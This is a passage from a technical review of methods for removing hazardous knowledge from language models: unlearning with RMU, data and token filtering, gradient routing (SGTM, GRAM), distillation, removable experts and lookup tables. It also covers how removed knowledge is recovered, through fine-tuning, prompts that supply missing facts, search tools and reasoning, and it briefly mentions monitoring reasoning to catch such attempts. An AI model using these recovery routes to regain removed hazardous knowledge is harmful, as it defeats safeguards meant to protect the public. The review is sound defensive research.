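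Reasoning also helps models answer questions that don't require several steps. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) compared three models with reasoning on and off. They used two sets of 1,000 questions, most of them about single facts, and sampled up to 100 answers to each question. With reasoning on, the models found the right answer at least once for more questions, in some cases nearly twice as many. Questions that required several steps didn't benefit more than simple ones, which suggests that reasoning mainly helped the models recall facts rather than derive them.

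The researchers traced the gain to two causes, one of which is extra computation. When they replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length, its accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. On the first set, the benefit grew until the repeated text reached about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

The other cause is that related facts act as cues. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name without reasoning, but got the right one when it reasoned by listing the kings in order. The researchers then extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, deleted any that revealed the answer, and supplied the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. These facts helped considerably more than meaningless text of similar length.

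Gekhman and colleagues studied ordinary models, so they didn't test whether reasoning brings back unlearned facts. Their results are most relevant when unlearning suppresses a fact but leaves it in the weights. A model that reasons first may then recall the fact even though it fails when asked directly, as Calderon and colleagues found for many facts in ordinary models. If the fact had been removed from the weights, the model would have to infer it from other facts.

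False cues have the opposite effect. On one question set, 71.1% of answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was correct, compared with 32.2% when at least one was false. Harder questions explain part of this gap because they produce more errors in both the reasoning and the answers, but a smaller gap remained between answers to the same question. Unlearning that makes a model wrong about related facts may therefore also make the targeted fact harder to recall, but the model loses those related facts too.

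### Supplying the missing piece

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that a user can put removed knowledge back through the prompt, even if the unlearning was perfect. In their example, a model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. The developer removes the concept of a tiger. The model still knows about cats, size and stripes, so one sentence in the prompt is enough to define a tiger again. If M is the original model, M̂ the unlearned one and X̂ the questions about tigers, then

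M̂(prompt + X̂) ≈ M(X̂)

A model that had never read about tigers would respond to the same sentence in the same way, and no unlearning method can do better. The developer could also remove the model's knowledge of stripes and size, but the model would then fail on zebras. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter prompts and outputs, but expect such filters to be imperfect.

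The paper makes its argument without experiments, but developers want models to have the ability it relies on. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) tests whether an unlearned model can still use the removed knowledge when the prompt supplies it, and treats failure as a side effect to be fixed. A method that removed this ability would do badly on that test.

This route works only if someone has the missing information. A user who doesn't know what a tiger is can't define one for the model. A search tool can remove that limit for anything published, because the model can look up the definition itself. Deleting a published fact from the weights therefore achieves little if the model can search freely. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which proposes a removal method, acknowledges that a model can be given the missing information, and treats removal as one of several layers of defence.

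### The cost of overlap

Removing a hazardous subject does more damage when it shares more with legitimate ones. RMU lowered the biology score of Yi-34B, a model with 34 billion parameters, from 75.3% to 30.7%, while its average on MMLU fell by only two points. But that average can hide large losses in single subjects. MMLU has more than 50 subjects, so a 30-point drop in one of them lowers the average by about half a point if all subjects count equally. In a smaller model, Li and colleagues found that scores for college biology and computer science held up, but scores for virology and computer security fell sharply, even though the questions in those two subjects are introductory.

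Li and colleagues prepared harmless biology texts for the retain set but found that RMU worked better with general Wikipedia articles, because text close to the forget set retaught the model the removed knowledge. They didn't try to unlearn chemistry, since they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage. They warn that unlearning cybersecurity knowledge may harm defenders as much as attackers. They suggest giving the unlearned model to the public and the full one to approved users, such as security professionals and virologists.

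Removing hazardous knowledge still damages related knowledge, even with newer models and methods. When *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) removed hazardous biology from Gemma 4, the other knowledge the model lost was mainly of neighbouring subjects, where its accuracy fell to 59.8%. RMU removed a similar amount of the target knowledge and left accuracy on those subjects at 60.4%. Such similar results from very different methods suggest that much of the loss comes from the overlap between hazardous biology and its neighbouring subjects, although this is only one comparison.

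Preventing a model from inferring the target does further damage to its other knowledge, because the supporting facts have to be removed too. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* found that when a model kept over 80% of the facts around a target, it usually also kept most of the facts supporting the target. Wang and colleagues measured this trade-off in their Harry Potter experiment, with 100 target facts per model. The table shows their results for the unlearning method NPO with a retain term. The chain score is 1 if unlearning broke at least one fact in every chain that supports a target, and 0 if the model is as confident of the chains as before. The next column gives the share of nearby facts for which the model's answer didn't change, and the last gives accuracy on a set of reasoning tasks, which was 0.90 for Qwen and 0.81 for Gemma before unlearning.

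| Model | Facts removed | Chain score | Nearby facts unchanged | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and a selected few | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets only | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and all supporting facts | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
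| Gemma4-31B | Targets and a selected few | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

In Qwen, careful selection broke most of the chains with modest damage to the surrounding knowledge. In Gemma, it left many chains intact, and removing everything destroyed most of the surrounding knowledge. Selection also worked less well on longer lists. In Qwen, the average chain score over five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, perhaps because the search missed more of the chains behind the additional targets. A hazardous field would involve far more than 200 facts, and its supporting facts are general science, whereas these tests used family relationships between fictional characters.

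### Details that nobody can guess

There is still a good case for removing facts, because a task can depend on a few details that general knowledge doesn't supply. Suppose a procedure has five settings, each with ten plausible values, and works only if all five are right. Someone who doesn't know the settings faces 100,000 combinations and, at one attempt a day, is unlikely ever to succeed, however well they understand the underlying science. Removing those five facts from a model would then block the task while leaving its knowledge of the science intact. Deeb and Roger's definition of removal covers facts of this kind.

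How much protection this gives depends on what else the model can do. If its general knowledge narrows each of the five settings to three values, 243 combinations remain. If the user can check each setting separately, 50 attempts are enough even with ten values each. A model with good judgement helps by ruling out unlikely values and interpreting failed attempts. The details must also be hard to find elsewhere, or the user can include them in a prompt and the model can look them up with a search tool.

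A model would need a long time to work out some of the removed details. Removing them could still be useful, because a developer who monitors the model's written reasoning might notice the attempt. This doesn't help with open-weight models, which anyone can run unmonitored. More capable models will also be able to rediscover more of the details.

It is less clear whether the same approach could remove skills. Skills depend partly on facts. A model that had lost the syntax of Python could not write Python programs, so removing enough of the right facts might remove a skill. But skills may be stored differently from isolated facts, because a skill can reuse the same steps across many tasks. Researchers might find those steps easier to locate and edit than a memorised fact. If legitimate tasks use the same steps, though, removing them would also make the model worse at those tasks.

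## Training models so that knowledge is absent or can be taken out

Facts in a language model share weights because ordinary training lets any text change almost any weight. A developer who controls the training can avoid this. The simplest way is to leave hazardous text out of the training data. The developer can also steer the hazardous knowledge into weights that can be deleted later, or train a new model to imitate only the outputs of an existing one.

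### Leaving the text out

Unlearning methods try to imitate a model that was never trained on the relevant text, which is what a perfect filter would produce. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some with and some without text related to biological threats. Their filter flags documents that contain at least two terms from a list drawn from papers on hazardous biology. A small classifier then keeps or drops each flagged document. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training. A stricter version skips the classifier and drops every flagged document, which removed about 8.4% of the main training documents.

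The researchers measured the result with the biology questions of WMDP. They found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so they left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the model assigned each answer a probability separately, without seeing the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. Their general abilities showed no clear loss.

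The researchers then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of papers related to biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by existing methods applied after pretraining. One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text, much as RMU does. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, which had only suppressed the hazardous knowledge. The same training left the filtered models' scores unchanged because they had never learned that knowledge and the harmless text didn't supply it.

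300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' training data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning could easily run thousands. They expect finding good text to train on to be harder.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this. However, no combination of defences worked when the model was fine-tuned and then given a prompt that contained the answer. The researchers also tried mixing falsified versions of the papers into the training text, but this gave no convincing benefit and often raised the models' scores. They suspect that text resembling biology helped the models guess.

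### Filtering words, and training against the subject

Filtering out whole documents can discard a long, useful article because of one hazardous paragraph. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared filtering documents with filtering individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In the strongest version of token filtering, a placeholder replaces each medical token and the training loss skips it. The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Both effects grew with model size.

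They also fine-tuned the largest models on medical papers until each predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model did. The token-filtered model needed 13 times as much text to reach that point as the RMU model, but the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much. Unexpectedly, token filtering also helped the model learn to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The document-filtered model refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

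Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the training tokens, and then used some of them in a different way. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, making the model worse at predicting them. The table shows results for models with about a billion parameters. Losses are relative to an unfiltered model, and a higher loss means worse predictions. The last column shows how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model.

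| Method | Loss on general text | Loss on biology questions | Medical tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | +0.01 | +0.59 | 2.09 million |

Suppressing medical knowledge with gradient ascent during training multiplied the amount of text needed to teach the model medicine by 20, and did little harm to its general predictions. Gradient ascent may mainly have made medicine harder to learn rather than removed more knowledge, since the filtered model had already gone without most of the medical text. After longer fine-tuning, on about 16 million tokens, the suppressed model's loss on medical questions fell to the level of the token-filtered model's but stayed above the document-filtered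 model's.

The figure of 0.10 million tokens for document filtering is also far below the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two tests measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and phrasing, long before it learns many of the facts in them. Answering questions about a subject is a more direct test of whether the model knows it.

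### Giving the knowledge its own weights

Any text that a filter misses trains the model in the usual way. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps the hazardous text in the training data but directs what the model learns from it into a small set of weights, which the developer later deletes. In December 2025, *Beyond Data Filtering* introduced an improved version called Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM). It reserves some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the target subject and applies a different rule to each kind of text.

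| Text | Weights in use | Weights that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as harmless | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The rule for harmless text trains the rest of the model to work without the reserved weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. For this one subject, the model then resembles Huang and colleagues' store without superposition. The earlier version of gradient routing blocked gradients as they passed through the activations, which disturbed the training of other weights and still let some of the target knowledge into them.

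The first experiment removed Spanish from a model with 64 million parameters trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. SGTM reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer for Spanish. The researchers left part of the Spanish text unlabelled to imitate an imperfect classifier. Even a small unlabelled share noticeably improved the model's Spanish with filtering, but with SGTM its Spanish improved much more slowly as that share grew.

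The researchers expressed this difference as leakage. When 20% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the model read 144 million Spanish tokens without masking. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had read only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was 965,000/144,000,000, or about 0.7%. For filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, since the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. SGTM's leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled, and it fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

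A likely reason is that the reserved weights already handle Spanish, so unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes those same weights. Gradient measurements support this for the reserved weights, which received much larger updates from Spanish than from English. But the other weights received updates of similar size from both languages, so update size can't be the whole explanation. Leakage is also an average over a language, so it doesn't show whether a particular fact in the unlabelled text reached the weights that remain.

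A second experiment tested SGTM using labels from a real classifier, which makes errors. A model with 254 million parameters was trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, and the knowledge to be removed was biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. SGTM was compared with two ways of filtering the training data. One filter removed only the biology articles, while a stricter one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. At any given level of general performance, the model trained with SGTM did worse on biology than a model trained with either filter. SGTM also slowed learning, which was equivalent to wasting about 5–6% of the training computation.

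To test recovery, the researchers fine-tuned the models on an equal mixture of biology and other text until they predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model. This took 13 million biology tokens for RMU, 85 million for the narrow filter, and 92 million each for SGTM and the strict filter. SGTM's result may be partly due to its model being slightly weaker overall. When the researchers compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match its general performance, its lead over the narrow filter disappeared towards the end.

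### Separate modules for separate subjects

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended gradient routing to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every MLP layer. A developer can then give a virologist a version with the virology module and everyone else a version without it. They tested GRAM on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code.

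A model's score on a subject is the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss. A score of 0.6 means that the model does as well as the ordinary one did after 60% of its training. Removal looks modest on this scale because much of what a model needs to predict any text is general knowledge of language. With full labels, GRAM scored close to filtering at every size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. With half the labels missing, a GRAM model with 800 million parameters scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering.

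GRAM needs much less computation than filtering when a developer wants several versions of a model. The experiment needed five versions, each with one of the four subjects or none, and filtering would need a separate training run for each. GRAM produced all five in one run that took no more computation than ordinary training. Its modules also worked in combination, so four modules allow 16 versions.

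Roland and colleagues tested recovery by fine-tuning each model on only about half a million tokens per removed subject, and GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did. They describe this as a limited adversary and expect partial recovery with substantially more text, even from filtered models. In the 800-million-parameter model, training on text about the four subjects also changed the shared weights half of the time. This helps the model learn the subjects, but it also puts some of the knowledge in the shared weights, which remain after removal. The researchers also don't know how later stages, such as training a model to follow instructions, would affect the separation.

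### Copying a model without its hidden weights

A developer with a finished model can still train a new one from it by distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities. The usual purpose is to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found that when unlearning has suppressed knowledge in the teacher, a student starting from random weights can copy the teacher's behaviour without acquiring most of that knowledge.

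Their oracle-matching experiment shows why the starting weights matter. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on the English text alone. They then trained two students to match the oracle's outputs on both languages, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both students ended up with almost the same outputs as the oracle. But when the researchers trained them on Korean, the student that started from the bilingual weights relearned it quickly, while the other took about as long as the oracle. The result was the same in an experiment where models had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

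Judged by its outputs, the student that began with the bilingual weights had unlearned Korean almost ideally. It behaved like a model never trained on Korean, yet its weights still made Korean easy to recover. The oracle also provides a baseline that tests of relearning speed usually lack.

In practice there is no oracle to copy, so Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearning methods to create the teacher, then distilled it into a student with random weights. They could use unlabelled training text because the student copies the teacher's predictions rather than the words that actually come next. The students relearned the removed knowledge more slowly than their teachers did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. This agrees with Kodama and colleagues' results on small networks, where a second network that imitated an unlearned one never recovered the missing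 clause.

How well distillation works depends on the teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left a teacher with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division. A method that trains the model towards uniform predictions on the forget set did better on both, with 80% and 1.3%. Distillation was also less effective after RMU than after this method. Distillation could also pass on individual facts, because a teacher's probabilities can contain an answer that the teacher never gives. After the partial deletion in the store of three capitals, for example, a student trained to copy all the scores would learn that Paris came a close second. Tests of relearning a language or a type of arithmetic are too broad to detect this.

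Distillation from random weights costs nearly as much as training a new model. Lee and colleagues reduced the cost by damaging the unlearned model instead of starting again. If θ stands for its weights and N for random noise, the student's starting weights are

θ_student = (1 − α)θ + αβN

where β sets the strength of the noise and α sets how much of the old model to replace. At α = 0 the student is the unlearned model itself, and at α = 1 with β = 1 it is completely random. Distillation then repairs the damage by training the student to match the undamaged teacher.

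A larger α made the knowledge harder to relearn but made the repair longer. For Korean, even α = 0.2 had a noticeable effect, and resistance to relearning rose roughly in line with the computation spent. For arithmetic, α had to be at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of retraining on filtered data while using 60–80% as much computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training text.

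The results were weaker on a real model. Lee and colleagues applied the method to Gemma-2-2B with α = 0.25 and no noise, so they only shrank the weights by a quarter. The model relearned WMDP's biology and cybersecurity knowledge more slowly, but its MMLU score fell by about 5%, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off between slower relearning and lost MMLU performance. The researchers think the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

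### Moving knowledge into removable experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router chooses which of a layer's MLPs, called experts, process each token. A developer can add or delete experts without changing the rest of the model. In October 2026, *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* introduced REX, a method that uses this modularity to relocate hazardous knowledge in a pretrained model.

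REX first adds eight new experts to each layer, copied from the experts used more often for hazardous text than for ordinary text. It also scales down the originals to weaken the knowledge they hold. It then trains the model further on both kinds of text. Only the new experts are updated on hazardous text, and only the old ones are used and updated on ordinary text. Extra loss terms train the router to send hazardous text to the new experts. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies a light version of RMU to the remaining ones.

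The table shows percentage accuracy on WMDP's biology questions (chance is 25%) for three models with 256 or 128 original experts per layer. The fine-tuning in the last two rows used 250 million tokens of general instructions, without the life-science material.

| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
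| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| The same, after fine-tuning | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| RMU alone, after fine-tuning | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |

Deleting the experts accounts for less than half of the drop in accuracy, and RMU accounts for the rest. Fine-tuning then returned Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 almost exactly to their accuracy before RMU. In those two models, only the drop from deleting the experts, about 20 percentage points, seems to last. This improves on RMU alone, but most of the knowledge was still in the weights.

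The paper reports better figures after fine-tuning (42.8%, 55.0% and 41.3%), which the researchers got by putting the new experts back, fine-tuning the complete model and deleting the experts again. The router sent related text to the new experts, so deleting them removed much of what the model had relearned. A developer can do this before releasing a model, but someone who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts to put back. The fourth row of the table is therefore a better guide to what happens after release. Fine-tuning on biology text would be an even harder test.

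Putting the experts back also raised Qwen3.5's accuracy from 32.4% to 80.8%. The researchers take this as evidence that the knowledge was in those experts, but deleting the same experts before RMU had lowered accuracy by only 19 points. RMU changed the remaining experts in three early layers. The returned experts probably let hazardous text bypass much of this disruption, which restored access to knowledge elsewhere in the model as well as to their own.

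### Facts in a separate store

Developers could also keep facts outside the main weights from the beginning, by putting them in a database and training the model to query it when it needs one. If the training loss excludes the answers the database returns, those answers are less likely to be stored in the weights. Deleting (France, capital, Paris) from the database would then mean deleting one row. The model may still have learned the fact from a sentence that nobody marked as a fact, so a proper deletion test would remove the row and then try to recover the answer from the weights.

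O'Brien and colleagues suggest a version of this for models that run on a developer's own servers, in which only trusted users of a filtered model would have access to a database of hazardous knowledge. Their test with abstracts supports part of the idea, since the filtered models could use information they had never learned when it was supplied as text. The test did not involve deleting a fact from a database that the model was trained to use. Fountzoulas tested deletion from a separate store and found that it worked, but that store only held facts from the current text temporarily.

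The Chinese AI company DeepSeek has built a large lookup table into a language model, using a design called Engram (*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, 2026). *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) describes how it works. At a few layers, for example the 2nd and 15th of 36, Engram takes sequences of two or three tokens from the text. Several hash functions, which turn any input into a number in a fixed range, convert each sequence into positions in a table of learned vectors. The model fetches the vectors at those positions and feeds them into its computation just before attention. In the largest version, the table holds 18.5 billion of the model's 39.5 billion parameters.

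Entries in this table have addresses, unlike the weights of an MLP, so a developer can calculate which entries the words "Eiffel Tower" use and set them to zero. But DeepSeek designed the table for efficiency, so that the model need not use computation to recall fixed phrases. The evaluation covers language modelling, knowledge, reasoning, reading comprehension, code and mathematics, but doesn't test whether clearing chosen entries removes a fact.

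There are reasons to expect that it often would not. Different phrases can share an entry, so clearing it to remove one fact may damage others. The same subject under another name uses different entries. The other 21 billion parameters could also store the fact, since nothing in the lookup prevents this. An address makes one copy easy to find, but the developer would still have to show that there were no others.

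### What each approach requires

The approaches differ most in when the developer must choose what to remove. The table shows this timing for each approach, along with its cost and the relevant tests of whether removed knowledge can be recovered.

| Approach | What the developer must know | Cost | Main recovery test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | The subject, and which texts cover it, before training | Under 1% for the classifier, but a full training run for each version | About 300 million tokens of related papers, 6.9 billion parameters |
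| SGTM | The subject, and labels for some of the text, before training | About 5–6% of training computation | Same relearning speed as strict filtering, 254 million parameters |
| GRAM | The subjects, and labels for some of the text, before training | About one ordinary training run for all versions | About half a million tokens per subject, up to 5 billion parameters |
| Distillation after unlearning | The subject and a small forget set, after training | 60–80% of retraining for the strongest results | Close to filtering in models of about 100 million parameters, weaker in Gemma-2-2B |
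| Removable experts | The subject and a forget set, after pretraining | Further training, on about 210–270 million tokens for biology | 250 million tokens of general instructions, with much of the knowledge returning |
| Engram | Which entries a fact uses | A different model design | No deletion test in its evaluation |

Filtering has the strongest evidence. *Deep Ignorance* tested it on fairly large models with questions about the subject itself, and it makes sense that filtering would work, because the model never read most of the relevant text. Its weakness is the classifier. According to *Beyond Data Filtering*, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are real targets. A developer who wants to miss few target documents must therefore discard a lot of harmless text.

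SGTM and GRAM are more attractive when labels are poor or when some users need the knowledge. The evidence that they remove it is mostly indirect. The remaining model predicts text about the subject badly and relearns the subject about as slowly as a filtered model would. Similar evidence supports distillation in small models. Distillation and removable experts can both deal with a subject that becomes a concern only after training. Researchers have tested removable experts on much more capable models, but the knowledge returned in those tests even though the models were given no hazardous text.

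Even filtering text out of training damages a model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. In every model that Glarou and Jaggi trained without medical text, including those where filtering was the only method used, the loss rose more on biology questions than on general ones.
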